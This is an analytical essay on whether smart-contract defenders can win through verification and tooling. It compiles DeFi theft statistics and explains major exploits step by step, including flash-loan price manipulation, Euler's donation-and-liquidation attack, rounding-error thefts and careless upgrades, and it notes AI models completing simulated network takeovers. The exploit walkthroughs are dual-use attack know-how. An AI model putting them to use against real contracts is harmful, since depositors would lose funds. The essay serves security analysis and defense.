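# Smart contract security as a test of whether defenders can win with verification and tooling

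## What does the defense-dominance thesis claim, and why test it on smart contracts?

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Anyone can call these programs, and they can hold and move money without a person approving each payment. Smart contract security aims to stop thieves from making the programs pay out money they shouldn't. Developers have worked on it for about a decade, using paid code reviews, rewards for people who report flaws, automatic checking tools and mathematical proofs, but thieves still take large sums.

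The defense-dominance thesis is the disputed claim that, with enough verification and tooling, protecting software becomes easier than breaking it. One of its best-known advocates is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the blockchain on which smart contracts first came into wide use. The Ethereum community has spent years trying the remedies he recommends on programs that hold real money, so the record of thefts from those programs is a good place to look for evidence.

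### Defensive accelerationism

Buterin set out his position in a November 2023 essay, a month after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress with few reservations. Buterin shared much of the enthusiasm but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. Some technologies make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to protect them, and he wanted builders to deliberately favor protection. The essay opens with a variant of an internet meme in which a boy stands at a fork between a bright castle and a dark one. As Buterin described it to Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, his version also puts danger behind the boy, so standing still is dangerous too.

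Buterin called the position d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. His reasoning is partly political. Where people can defend themselves easily, as in mountainous Switzerland, they have less need of a powerful protector and can govern themselves more freely. Where defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest, as he wrote in his January 2025 follow-up, *d/acc*.

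The agenda covers epidemics, physical infrastructure and misinformation as well as computers. On computers, Buterin's 2023 evidence was that most of the money in cryptocurrency wallets had stayed there for over a decade, even though anyone able to hack them could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars. This supports the case for defenders, but only narrowly, because much of that money is protected by a simple digital signature check, and the security of a simple check is weak evidence about complicated programs.

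The 2025 follow-up put more weight on computer security. Critics from the AI safety community had told Buterin that superintelligent AI might be only a few years away, too soon to build good defenses, and that governments would have to slow AI down. He found this the most compelling objection to his first essay. He supported legal liability for harm that AI does and, if that proved too weak, a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He regarded both as stopgaps that would buy time for defensive technology. The first route to an AI takeover on his list was that the AI "hacks our computers", and much of the plan would fail if cyber defense cannot be made to work.

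In the same text, Buterin called crypto communities natural early users and testbeds for d/acc technologies. He was thinking mainly of tools that work on whole groups, such as defenses against disease and misinformation. But he also listed formal verification (mathematically proving that a program does what it should) among the technologies that would benefit both Ethereum and the wider world.

By the spring of 2026, AI models had become very good at finding flaws in software, and many people concluded that secure code was a lost cause. Buterin replied in a May 18 post, reproduced by the crypto news outlet Bankless, that he had "a much more optimistic take". In *A shallow dive into formal verification* (2026), he gives the full argument. He accepts that AI bug-finding is a severe challenge but considers it transitional, and he expects an eventual equilibrium that favors defenders more than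 the past did. He argues that vulnerabilities have been declining for decades thanks to safer programming languages, better testing, software that confines each part to the permissions it needs, and a growing stock of well-reviewed code that others can reuse. AI that writes proofs would speed up this trend. He still expects bugs to keep multiplying in less important software, while a small "secure core" on which everything else depends gets the strictest treatment.

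### The case for the attackers

One view Buterin rejects is that securing a system comes down to outspending whoever wants to break it. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, a blog post from April 2026, states this view in full. It starts from a test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and estimated that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts, and no other model finished it. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and cost about $12,500. The institute saw no point, within the budgets it tested, at which more tokens stopped helping.

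If that pattern holds generally, a defender is safe only after using more tokens to find flaws than any attacker will use to exploit them, and the attacker's budget depends on what a break-in is worth. The title refers to proof of work, the mechanism by which computers on the Bitcoin network compete to extend the ledger. Computers that use more computing power win more often.

The test supports a weaker claim than this. It measured whether a model could complete one attack on one fixed network, and it could not show whether a carefully hardened program eventually runs out of flaws. Defenders can also share the cost of finding flaws. Many companies rely on the same open-source libraries, so the money each spends on searching them protects the others too, although a widely used library is also a more valuable target.

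Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, came to the opposite conclusion after using the same model. Its *The zero-days are numbered* (a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix) reports that an early version of Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities, all of which Mozilla fixed in a single release. Two versions before, an earlier Anthropic model had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla concedes that attackers have had the advantage, because they need only one flaw while the defender must find them all. Attackers have profited from flaws that automatic tools missed but a patient expert could find in months of work. Mozilla hopes that once machines can find everything the expert can, defenders will be able to find those flaws cheaply too.

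The disagreement is about whether a program has few enough exploitable flaws for defenders to find them all. If a program has forty and the defender fixes all forty, an attacker with a hundred times the budget still has nothing to exploit. If every new search finds more, both sides have to keep spending indefinitely. Mozilla asserts that defects are finite, but its count of 271 doesn't prove this, because it came from one search and nobody knows how many flaws that search missed. Mozilla also warns that code written by AI could outgrow human understanding and gain flaws as fast as anyone removes them.

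Formal verification matters so much to Buterin's side because it offers defenders an alternative to racing attackers to find bugs. Even if a search finds no bugs, a longer one might. But a sound proof that a program can never do a certain thing holds whatever the attacker's budget, as long as the proof covers the right property and the program runs as the proof assumes.

### Three claims

Buterin's position combines several claims that could stand or fall separately. Three of them are open to testing:

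- (a) More verification and tooling lowers losses.
- (b) Developers can make a small body of critical code secure.
- (c) AI shifts the balance toward defenders.

Claim (a) is about money, and fewer bugs do not guarantee smaller losses, because thieves may move to flaws that the tools miss or target the people who run a system. Losses should also be measured relative to the money at risk, since a sector that holds ten times as much will probably lose more even if each program in it is safer. Claim (b) could be true while (a) is false, if a core of well-proved software survived while thieves kept robbing the rest. Claim (c) depends on who uses the new models first and what they can do with a discovery, so counting the flaws that AI finds will not settle it.

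### How smart contracts work

A blockchain user controls one or more addresses, which work roughly like account numbers. Each ordinary address has a private key, a long secret number, and anyone who has the key can sign transactions for that address. A transaction is an instruction to send money or to run a program called a smart contract. The network's computers check the signature, carry out the instruction and record the result. No bank can reverse a payment, so a stolen key or a faulty program usually means a lasting loss.

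One transaction can contain many steps, and either all of them take effect or none do. If the ninth step of ten fails, the network undoes the first eight and the user loses only the processing fee.

Decentralized finance (DeFi) consists of financial services, called protocols, that are built from smart contracts. In a lending protocol, depositors put assets into a contract, and borrowers draw on them after leaving collateral worth more than the loan. The market value of all the assets on deposit is the protocol's total value locked (TVL), which is roughly the most a thief could take.

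Protocols depend on outside components. A contract can't look up a price on the internet, so a lender that needs to value collateral relies on an oracle, a service that feeds outside data to contracts. Assets also can't move directly from one blockchain to another. A bridge gets around this, usually by locking them in a contract on the first chain and issuing matching tokens on the second. The locked assets accumulate in that contract, and anyone who can forge the message that releases them can empty it.

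A flash loan is an unsecured loan that the borrower must repay within the same transaction, and it has no close equivalent in ordinary finance. If the repayment fails, the network reverses the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender can offer millions to a stranger without fear of default. Honest traders use flash loans to profit from price differences between exchanges, and thieves use them to gain brief control of large sums for their attacks.

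In a hypothetical attack, a thief owns $1 million worth of an obscure token. She takes a flash loan of $20 million and spends it on the same token at a small exchange, which drives the price up tenfold. A poorly designed lending protocol uses an oracle that reads the token's price from that exchange, so it now values her original tokens at $10 million and lets her borrow $7 million against them. She sells the newly bought tokens to the exchange, recovers the $20 million less trading fees, and repays the flash loan. She never repays the $7 million, so she forfeits her original tokens and ends up about $6 million richer before fees. The whole attack fits in one transaction, and every contract involved follows its code.

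Smart contracts are harder to repair than most software. By default, developers can't change a contract's code after deploying it, so any flaw stays. This also protects users, since nobody can change the rules on them later. Many teams instead choose an upgradeable design, in which a small permanent contract holds the money and passes each request to a second contract that contains the rules. An administrator can repair a flaw by redirecting the first contract to a new version of the second, but anyone who steals the administrator's key can install rules that send them all the money.

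The difference matters for claim (c). The security writer Bruce Schneier endorsed Mozilla's optimism in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) on the assumption that defenders can patch and get the patches "out to users quickly". Firefox meets that condition, but a contract that nobody can change does not, so AI helps its defender mostly before deployment. Afterward, the best the defender can usually do is warn people to withdraw their money.

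Developers have three main ways to find or learn of flaws before attackers exploit them. In an audit, hired specialists review a contract's code for a limited time and write a report. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay whoever reports a flaw instead of exploiting it. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Specifications often include invariants, properties that must hold before and after every operation, such as a lender's assets covering its deposits. Websites that display blockchain data also call a contract "verified" when its published source code matches the deployed program, but that label has nothing to do with proofs.

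### Why the thefts are a natural test

The people who hold the thesis built this software and have had good reason to make it safe. The program of Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference, quotes Buterin's view that "ethereum's biggest technical risk probably is bugs in code" in its entry for a 2024 panel called *Formal Verification in the Ethereum Protocol*. The same entry says that formal verification was not yet widely adopted. The record up to then is therefore mostly a test of audits, bounties and automatic tools, and proofs have a shorter history.

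Smart contract thefts leave unusually open evidence. A company may hide a break-in or never notice it, but a theft from a smart contract appears on a public ledger, with the time, the amount and each step the thief took. The ledger also contains the contract's compiled code, and many teams publish their source code and audit reports. Investigators can often establish which flaw the thief used and whether anyone had reviewed that part of the code. The main gap is stolen keys, because the ledger records that a valid signature moved the money but not how the thief got the key.

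Attackers also have a strong motive, because a successful attack on a contract gives them the money within seconds. Someone who breaks into a hospital's computers still has to find a buyer for the records or extort a ransom. Santiago Cuellar, a research engineer at the formal methods company Galois, calls DeFi's billions "very juicy targets for hackers" in Galois' *Formal Verso*.

The payoff makes it possible to quantify the argument about outspending. The ten Mythos attempts in the British test cost about $125,000 in total. An attacker who spends that much on a contract holding $10 million breaks even with about a 1.25% chance of taking everything. The developers earn only fees on those deposits, so they may find it hard to spend as much on defense.

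Public code, instant payment to attackers and contracts that nobody can repair make smart contracts harder to defend than most software. How far their lessons apply to other software is a separate question. These conditions also make the record informative, because weak defenses tend to fail quickly and in public, and a contract that has held a large sum for years has probably drawn many attempts to rob it.

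## How much is stolen from DeFi, and is the rate falling?

Thieves took about three quarters less from DeFi in 2025 than in 2022, but losses rose again in 2026. News reports often give a different picture because most of them count thefts across the whole crypto industry. These include thefts from centralized exchanges, which hold customers' assets much as a bank does, and phishing, in which a thief tricks someone into giving up a password or approving a payment. Neither requires a flaw in a smart contract.

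The gap grew much wider in October 2026, when a thief took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest exchange. Binance said the cause was probably a compromised developer laptop (Roberts, *The $6.3 billion Binance hack*, 2026). DefiLlama, a website that tracks DeFi, recorded $8.84 billion in crypto thefts for 2026 up to November 28, 72% of it from Binance. Its total for DeFi thefts over all years is $9.35 billion.

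### Losses year by year

Immunefi, a company that runs bug bounties, recorded DeFi losses of $2.62 billion for 2022, $534 million for 2024 and $680.3 million for 2025, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). For the first half of 2026, the auditing firm QuillAudits counted $935.3 million from 87 DeFi hacks, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). Evidence for the earliest years is weaker. *The $77B DeFi Hack Tracker*, a post by the blockchain infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz, lists $100 million from 16 exploits in 2020 and $2.5 billion from 62 in 2021.

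Chainalysis, which traces payments on blockchains, puts thefts across all of crypto at $3.8 billion for 2022 (Devitt, *Hackers Stole More Than $21,000,000 From Decentralized Finance Platforms Last Month*, 2023), nearly $2.2 billion for 2024 (The Block, *From Bybit to GMX*) and $3.4 billion for 2025 (The Block, *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*). The auditing company CertiK publishes monthly net losses, which exclude frozen or returned money. Adding up the monthly figures on its *Security Dashboard* gives yearly totals from 2023 on.

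| Year | DeFi only | Who counted DeFi | All crypto, Chainalysis | All crypto, net, CertiK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.10B | BlockEden.xyz | – | – |
| 2021 | $2.50B | BlockEden.xyz | – | – |
| 2022 | $2.62B | Immunefi | $3.8B | – |
| 2023 | – | – | – | $1.93B |
| 2024 | $0.53B | Immunefi | $2.2B | $3.09B |
| 2025 | $0.68B | Immunefi | $3.4B | $3.86B |
| 2026 | $0.94B (January to June) | QuillAudits | – | $6.14B (to November 21) |

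DeFi losses fell 80% between 2022 and 2024 and then rose 27% in 2025. Hacken, another auditing company, also found a rise in 2025. The quarterly DeFi figures in its *The Q1 2026 Blockchain Security & Compliance Report Is Here* (2026) add up to $474 million for 2024 and $647 million for 2025. If QuillAudits' count is comparable, DeFi lost more in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

By CertiK's figures, losses across all of crypto have risen every year since 2023. DeFi's share of the stolen money fell from about 69% in 2022 to 20% in 2025, based on a comparison of Immunefi's and Chainalysis's totals. Some of the improvement in DeFi may therefore be due to thieves finding better targets elsewhere.

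### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for losses across all of crypto in 2024 range from $1.27 billion to $3.09 billion. The lowest comes from DefiLlama data that CoinGeek (2024) reported near the end of that year, and the highest comes from CertiK's dashboard. The security firm SlowMist counted $2.01 billion, according to Unlock Blockchain, and Hacken's four quarterly totals add up to $2.46 billion.

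Much of the disagreement comes from what each firm counts. For the first half of 2026, *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026), by the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, reports $972 million from 207 hacks, while CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) reports $1.32 billion from 344 incidents. CertiK's total includes $366 million from phishing, which TRM leaves out. Without phishing, CertiK's total is $949 million, close to TRM's. Immunefi reports the same half-year total and number of hacks as TRM, so the two firms probably share a source and don't independently confirm each other.

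One widely repeated figure for the same half-year is about $840 million across 212 incidents, including $635 million in April. It appears in *$840M Lost to DeFi Exploits in Six Months* (2026), a blog post by the DeFi trading platform Portals, which names no source for the total. The April figure is plausible because thefts from two protocols, KelpDAO and Drift, came to $577 million that month. The half-year total is lower than the other firms' counts. DefiLlama's July newsletter (2026) reported over $1 billion for the year so far, from just over 140 exploits.

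Collectors also differ in how they value a theft. Issuers of some tokens can freeze them after a theft, so the thief can't spend them. The tracing firm Arkham put the Binance theft at around $5.9 billion. White, in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance* (2026), considered this inflated because it included frozen tokens and valued rarely traded ones at prices the thief could never get. CertiK reports about $6.6 billion gross and $3.72 billion net for October 2026.

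Totals also grow after publication, as firms learn of more thefts. CertiK's report on the first half of 2026 listed 344 incidents and net losses of $1.20 billion. By November 21, its dashboard showed 409 incidents and $1.32 billion for the same months. Recent periods therefore tend to look better than they will a year later.

### How much comes from faulty code?

Code flaws account for most of the thefts but a small share of the money stolen. TRM attributes about 15% of hacks and 76% of losses in the first half of 2026 to compromises of the systems and credentials that control assets, mainly key theft. Smart contract exploits made up 125 of the 207 hacks and at most the remaining 24% of losses, about $233 million. CertiK attributes $151.6 million in losses to code flaws, across 204 incidents.

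Hacken's figures fall between the two. It counted $86.2 million in losses from contract flaws in the first quarter. For the second quarter, it attributed 88.3% of $764 million in losses to compromised keys, signers (the people or machines that approve transactions) and infrastructure, according to Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026). Contract flaws therefore caused at most $89 million in losses that quarter and $176 million over the half-year. Hacken's total for contract flaws in the same half of 2025 was about $290 million, so these losses fell by at least about 40%. This is only weak evidence of a trend, because one quarter accounted for $263 million of the 2025 total and the other for $27.5 million.

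An often-quoted figure for the first quarter of 2026 makes the improvement look much larger. Coinpedia's *If Smart Contracts Are Getting Safer, Why Is Crypto Still Losing $450M* (2026) cites DefiLlama for an 89% year-on-year fall in "smart contract exploit losses" and concludes that audits were working. BlockEden.xyz (2026) gives the same 89% as the fall in all DeFi hack losses, and explains that the total for the first quarter of 2025 included the $1.4 billion theft from Bybit, a centralized exchange. Without Bybit, losses fell about 6%, from roughly $180 million to $169 million.

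But losses from code exploits alone, as counted by Hacken, rose 213% between the same two quarters, from $27.5 million to $86.2 million. The theft of $26.4 million from a protocol called Truebit accounts for almost a third of the later figure, but losses more than doubled even without it. So the 89% figure isn't evidence that code got safer.

CertiK's figures for November 2026 need similar care. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that CertiK recorded $268.2 million in losses, including $207.6 million from 11 wallet breaches and $21.5 million from 34 incidents in its "exploit" category. But the largest loss, $133 million, came from an attack on the French banking group Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, which described unauthorized transfers from its own bank account. That is more than the roughly $61 million lost in all the other categories combined, so CertiK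 must have counted it as a wallet breach. The other ten wallet breaches cost about $75 million.

CertiK's "exploit" category doesn't always mean faulty code either. It totaled $6.41 billion for October 2026, so it must include the Binance theft, which DefiLlama attributes to keys leaked through infrastructure. DefiLlama lists November's $40 million theft from the exchange Mercado Bitcoin as "protocol logic", with the technique unknown, although the attackers broke into a company system. Anyone using these categories to judge smart contracts has to check the largest entries one by one.

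### Losses relative to the money at risk

Dividing losses by total value locked adjusts for changes in the size of the sector. It also partly cancels out price changes, because higher token prices raise the value of both deposits and stolen funds.

Total value locked (TVL) in DeFi fell from roughly $170 billion at the start of 2022 to roughly $40 billion at the end. Immunefi's figure of $2.62 billion stolen is 2.5% of the midpoint, $105 billion, but it is 1.5% of the January TVL and 6.6% of the December TVL.

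The $935.3 million in losses that QuillAudits counted for the first half of 2026 is 1.3% of the $74.05 billion TVL that DefiLlama reported in July. Equal losses in the second half would make the yearly rate 2.5%, the same as in 2022. Losses seem to have slowed in the autumn, at least in DeFi. DefiLlama's running total of DeFi losses was $9.286 billion on October 29, according to an earlier version of its *Crypto Hacks* dashboard, and had grown by only about $59 million by November 28. If the whole second half matched that pace, the rate for 2026 would be about 1.7%.

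The rate was lower in 2025. TVL stayed above its July 2026 level throughout that year, so Immunefi's $680 million comes to less than 1% of TVL. Chainalysis's review of 2025 also found that DeFi losses had stayed low while TVL recovered. In earlier cycles, more deposits had usually brought more successful attacks, so the firm thought the change might reflect real progress in security. The first half of 2026 weakens that interpretation, but mostly because of thefts that didn't depend on faulty contract code. Doubling CertiK's half-year figure for losses from code flaws gives about $300 million a year, or 0.4% of the July TVL.

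### A few giant thefts and many small ones

Yearly totals depend largely on whether they include one or two giant thefts. According to PYMNTS's *Crypto Thefts Reached $3.4 Billion in 2025*, the three largest thefts of 2025 made up 69% of Chainalysis's total, and the largest was, for the first time, more than 1,000 times the size of the median theft. In the first half of 2026, the thefts from KelpDAO and Drift made up 59% of TRM's total.

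This lets people argue for almost any trend by choosing which thefts to leave out. CertiK's raw total for the first half of 2026 was 47% lower than a year earlier. CertiK argues for excluding Bybit, which turns the fall into a 28% rise. If KelpDAO and Drift are also excluded from the 2026 figure, losses fell 28%. CertiK sells audits and monitoring, and it chose the comparison that shows losses growing. None of the three is simply right, because excluding giant thefts shows the losses in an ordinary month, but depositors lose the money in giant thefts too.

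The number of thefts has risen in 2026, and a few very large thefts affect it less than they affect the amount stolen. TRM counted 207 hacks in the first half of the year, up from 83 a year earlier, and DefiLlama counted 99 in the second quarter, its most for any quarter. CertiK's count was flat, at 344 against 345, because a fall in phishing cases from 132 to 63 offset a 32% rise in all other incidents. The trend was the opposite in 2025, when SlowMist's count fell from 410 to 200.

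Counts also have a weakness, because they depend on how small a theft a firm records. DefiLlama's list for October 2026 includes a loss of 70 cents at a protocol called Coffer. If firms record thefts more thoroughly, the count rises even when the number of thefts hasn't changed.

The typical theft is small. TRM's median for the first half of 2026 was about $219,000, while the mean was $4.7 million. CertiK's median, which includes phishing, was $230,784 in the first half of 2024 (*2024 Q2H1 Hack3d Report*, 2024), $103,966 in 2025 (CoinMarketCap, *Crypto Hacks Hit $3.3B Despite 162 Fewer Incidents, Certik Reports*), and $138,703 in the first half of 2026. The median DeFi exploit in Immunefi's data shrank by 75% between 2022 and 2025.

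The median theft can fall because security has improved or because small thefts have become more common. Suppose one year has five thefts, worth $50,000, $200,000, $1 million, $5 million and $20 million, so the median is $1 million. If the next year has the same five thefts plus six more of $50,000 each, the median falls 95% to $50,000, even though the larger thefts continued and the total rose slightly.

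### Was the wave of hacks a false alarm?

In May 2026, Manuel Aráoz, founder of the smart contract security company OpenZeppelin, declared "all of DeFi unsafe" after thieves stole about $630 million in April. Many people suspected that attackers were using AI to find flaws and expected one protocol after another to be hacked. Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, later called this "hackpocalypse" a "false alarm". He argued that 2026 had seen "a lower rate of hacked $ per month", even with April included, and that the median hack was getting smaller each year.

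Both men have a financial interest in their positions. Warnings help a security company find customers, and an investor with holdings in the sector benefits when people have confidence in it. The firms that produced the figures have similar interests. CertiK, Hacken and QuillAudits sell audits, and Immunefi sells bug bounties, which it partly credits for the decline since 2022.

Qureshi's point about monthly losses was correct for crypto as a whole when he made it. Net losses reported by CertiK averaged $221 million a month in the first half of 2026, compared with $322 million in 2025 and $257 million in 2024. But the dispute is about DeFi, and there his point was wrong if the comparison is with 2025. DeFi losses that year averaged $57 million a month according to Immunefi, while the KelpDAO and Drift thefts alone averaged $96 million a month over the first half of 2026. The DeFi rate was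 still lower than the $218 million a month of 2022.

His second point fits the longer record better than it fits the latest figures. Immunefi's and CertiK's medians both fell in the years up to 2025, but CertiK's was a third higher in the first half of 2026 than in 2025. Even a continued fall would not have shown that the danger had passed, because an increase in small thefts would also lower the median.

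Aráoz's warning is harder to test, because a contract can be unsafe for years before anyone robs it. But the collapse people feared hadn't come by the summer. CertiK put net losses at $66 million in May and $88 million in June, two of the three lowest monthly totals of the year. If attackers had suddenly become much better at finding valuable flaws, losses from code exploits should have jumped, but Hacken put them at $86 million in the first quarter and at most $89 million in the second.

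The number of incidents kept rising after Qureshi said the alarm was over. CertiK recorded 223 in the second quarter, 255 in the third, and 96 in October, compared with 56 in January. Net losses rose 21% from the second quarter to the third. Much of that increase came from outside DeFi, since the largest theft of the third quarter was $387 million from Bitget, another centralized exchange.

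## What do attackers exploit: faulty code, faulty design or stolen keys?

Thieves exploit all three. Faulty code and faulty design account for most incidents, but thieves stole most of the money taken across crypto since early 2025 by attacking the people and servers around contracts that worked as their developers intended. This limits what verification alone can achieve, because a proof about a contract doesn't stop a thief who tricks an authorized person into signing.

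### Fifty severe thefts

Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), traced 50 severe thefts from smart contracts, worth $1.09 billion in total, to their root causes. They began with 337 attacks from four public collections, at most the 100 most recent from each. They ranked the attacks by loss, kept those on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, and dropped any that lacked a clear account of the flaw. The cases date from April 2022 to April 2025.

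Each case also had to involve at least one contract vulnerability, so the study leaves out thefts caused only by stolen private keys, failed infrastructure or human error. One such theft, from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, took more money than all 50 cases together.

The study sorts the cases into four root causes of nearly equal size. Adding up the losses it lists for each case gives a less even picture:

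| Root cause | Cases | Share of cases | Losses | Share of losses | Largest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed economic design and protocol logic | 12 | 24% | $379M | 35% | Euler Finance, $197M |
| Failures in upgrades, key management and governance | 12 | 24% | $313M | 29% | Nomad, $190M |
| Unsafe trust in outside data or contracts | 12 | 24% | $223M | 20% | BonqDAO, $120M |
| Implementation bugs | 14 | 28% | $179M | 16% | Fei Rari, $80M |

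Implementation bugs, the ordinary programming mistakes that most security tools look for, are the most common cause and the least costly. The list of losses counts the theft from LI.FI, a service for moving assets between blockchains, twice, and it puts the loss at the exchange WooFi at $85 million, when it was about $8.5 million. The breakdown also omits a $13 million theft from the lender Abracadabra, which the table above counts under design because that makes the totals match. Correcting the double count and the WooFi figure cuts design's share of losses to 30% and raises implementation's to 18%, which is still the smallest.

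Only 19 of the 50 severe thefts in the sample depended on a code defect alone. The others combined two or more weaknesses or needed a human mistake, and about a third involved errors such as wrong upgrade settings or access that a former developer still had. The stablecoin project Infini, for example, lost $49.5 million after failing to revoke a developer's privileges. So stolen or misused access appears even in a study that tried to exclude it. Because the researchers picked large, well-documented cases, the sample can't be used to estimate how common each cause is among all thefts.

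In eight of the 12 cases listed under unsafe trust in outside data or contracts, the contract acted on input from a user or another contract without checking it properly. In the other four, the thief manipulated a price that the contract relied on, as in the earlier hypothetical attack on a lender. Those four accounted for about $162 million of the group's $223 million in losses. Across the whole sample, price manipulation was the main vulnerability in 13 cases and cost about $280 million. When an attack chained price manipulation with other weaknesses, one of those weaknesses always made the manipulation possible.

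The theft of about $40 million from the derivatives exchange GMX in July 2025 shows how such a chain works. The thief exploited reentrancy, a flaw in which a contract hands control to someone else before it has finished its own work. Vora, Lei and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenZeppelin, explain that GMX's contract sent ether (Ethereum's currency) to a customer while processing an order, so the customer's program could act while GMX's records were out of date. The thief's program opened a $15 million bet on falling prices that GMX's running totals missed, which raised the calculated price of a share in GMX's pool from $1.45 to $27. The thief redeemed shares at the higher price, then returned the money in exchange for a 10% reward.

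Vora and colleagues call this a design flaw, whereas Rezaei and colleagues classify reentrancy as an implementation bug. For the Euler hack, the answer depends heavily on such classifications.

### Euler Finance: an account that made itself insolvent

Between 08:56 and 09:00 UTC on March 13, 2023, the lending protocol Euler Finance went from solvent to $197 million in deficit. Rezaei and colleagues found none of the familiar coding mistakes in the contract. They blame the combination of three features that were harmless separately: a minor function with a missing check, a discount for liquidators, and a flash loan.

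When a borrower's collateral no longer comfortably covers their debt, a lender like Euler lets anyone act as liquidator. The liquidator takes over some of the borrower's debt and is rewarded by receiving the borrower's deposits at a discount. If a borrower has $100 in deposits and $80 in debt, and the discount is 20%, the liquidator takes over the $80 of debt and receives the $100 of deposits. The lender loses nothing, because the $20 reward comes from the borrower's excess collateral.

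If the borrower's debt already exceeds the deposits, the lender pays for the discount. Lenders normally avoid this by starting liquidation early. Euler's customers could get around this protection because a function that let them give some of their deposits to the protocol's reserve didn't check whether they could still cover their debts afterward. The function looked harmless, since nobody has an obvious reason to give money away.

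This example uses invented round numbers. A thief borrows $20 million through a flash loan and deposits it in one account. The lender lets customers borrow and redeposit in a single step, so the thief adds another $180 million of deposits and $180 million of debt to the account without any cash leaving the lender. The thief then gives $40 million of the deposits to the lender's reserve. The thief also controls a second account, which acts as liquidator with a 20% discount.

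| | Deposits | Debt | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account, after borrowing | $200M | $180M | $20M |
| First account, after the gift | $160M | $180M | –$20M |
| Second account, after the liquidation | $160M | $128M | $32M |
| First account, after the liquidation | $0 | $52M | –$52M |
| Lender's reserve | $40M | – | $40M |

The second account pays 80% of the deposits' value, so it takes over $128 million of debt in return for $160 million of deposits. It uses $128 million of the deposits to cancel the debt and withdraws the remaining $32 million in cash. After repaying the flash loan, the thief has $12 million. The lender took in $20 million and paid out $32 million, and the first account, now empty, still owes it $52 million. Even if the lender cancels the $40 million in its reserve, its other depositors are $12 million short.

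The thief's profit is the discount times the deposits left in the first account, minus the original stake, or 0.2 × $160 million – $20 million = $12 million. If there is no discount, the second account gains nothing and the thief loses the stake. If the first account can't borrow heavily against itself, the discount applies to too little money to recover the stake. And if the lender checks solvency after the gift, the gift fails and the attack can't continue.

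Rezaei and colleagues classify Euler as a design failure because, in their words, "the code executed exactly as intended". That is true of the discount but doubtful for the gift function. A lender intends its customers to stay solvent, and the function lacked a check to enforce this, so a developer could reasonably call it a bug. In their own list, the researchers label Euler with an access control flaw as well as a logic flaw. Moving Euler alone to the implementation category would raise that category's share of the listed losses from 16% to 34%.

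How an exploit is labelled matters less to defenders than whether a tool could have found the problem. A computer can check an invariant such as "No action by a customer may leave that customer's account insolvent", and the person who writes it doesn't need to foresee the gift or the liquidation. Verification can therefore catch some design flaws, when someone thinks to write down the right rule.

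### Rounding errors and careless upgrades

The November 2025 theft from the exchange Balancer, which Vora and colleagues put at more than $121 million, came from an arithmetic error. Contracts on Ethereum calculate in whole numbers, so they count tokens in tiny units, usually a billion billion to one token, and must round any fraction of a unit. Balancer's pools converted amounts between tokens by multiplying them by an exchange rate, and the contract always rounded the result down.

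On a normal trade, this rounding loses the pool less than one unit, which is too little to notice. But 17 units at a rate of about 1.058 should convert to 17.99 units, and the contract recorded 17, so the pool lost more than 5% of the trade's value. The thief first shrank a pool's balances to a handful of units, then made many trades that each gained from the rounding. Balancer let customers settle many trades together at the end, so the thief could accumulate these gains before paying anything. A contract avoids this by rounding in its own favor, up or down depending on the direction of the trade.

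Euler lacked a rule, which let users do something harmful. Balancer had the right rule but made a slight error in the calculation. Tests with ordinary amounts would pass despite this error, so finding it requires testing extreme values or a proof that covers every value.

Later that month, a thief exploited a rounding error and a second mistake at Yearn, a protocol that invests its customers' deposits. Repeated rounding reduced one number in a pool's calculations to zero, which made the pool issue far too many tokens. The thief used the excess to bring the recorded supply of tokens down to zero. The contract then ran setup code that its developers meant to run only once, in which a subtraction went below zero and wrapped around to a huge number. The thief received about 2.35 × 10^56 units of the token and used them to empty a related pool.

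The Nomad bridge lost $190 million in August 2022 because its developers accidentally added zero to its list of trusted roots during an upgrade. A root is a number that identifies a batch of messages, and Nomad paid out only on messages from batches whose roots were on the list. Ethereum contracts read empty records as zero, so a message that nobody had checked appeared to belong to a trusted batch. Anyone could then write a message that released money.

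Rezaei and colleagues group Nomad with three other thefts that followed a deployment or upgrade, with total losses of $215.5 million. At the Ronin bridge, which lost $12 million in August 2024, an incomplete upgrade left a value unset, and withdrawals went through with almost no approval. The researchers consider the compiled code free of bugs in all four cases, so a review of the code alone could easily miss the danger. They recommend automatic tests that inspect the contract's settings right after an upgrade and block the upgrade if, for example, a trusted value is zero. They also suggest running new code for 24 hours with little money in it, requiring several people to approve each step, and adding a circuit breaker, which halts the contract when withdrawals look abnormal. All of these measures are cheap compared with the $190 million stolen from Nomad, although the 24-hour wait also delays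 urgent repairs.

Some attackers search on a large scale for careless deployments. Many teams deploy an upgradeable contract in one transaction and configure it in another. In July 2025, researchers discovered a campaign in which attackers acted between the two transactions to insert their own program, which passed every request on to the real one and gave them hidden control. It also falsified the records that websites use to show which program a contract runs, so developers who checked saw the legitimate one. Most of the affected protocols recovered their funds, but attackers used the method to rob Kinto that same month and USPD in December. A team can prevent this attack by deploying and configuring a contract in a single transaction.

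### Thefts in which the contracts worked

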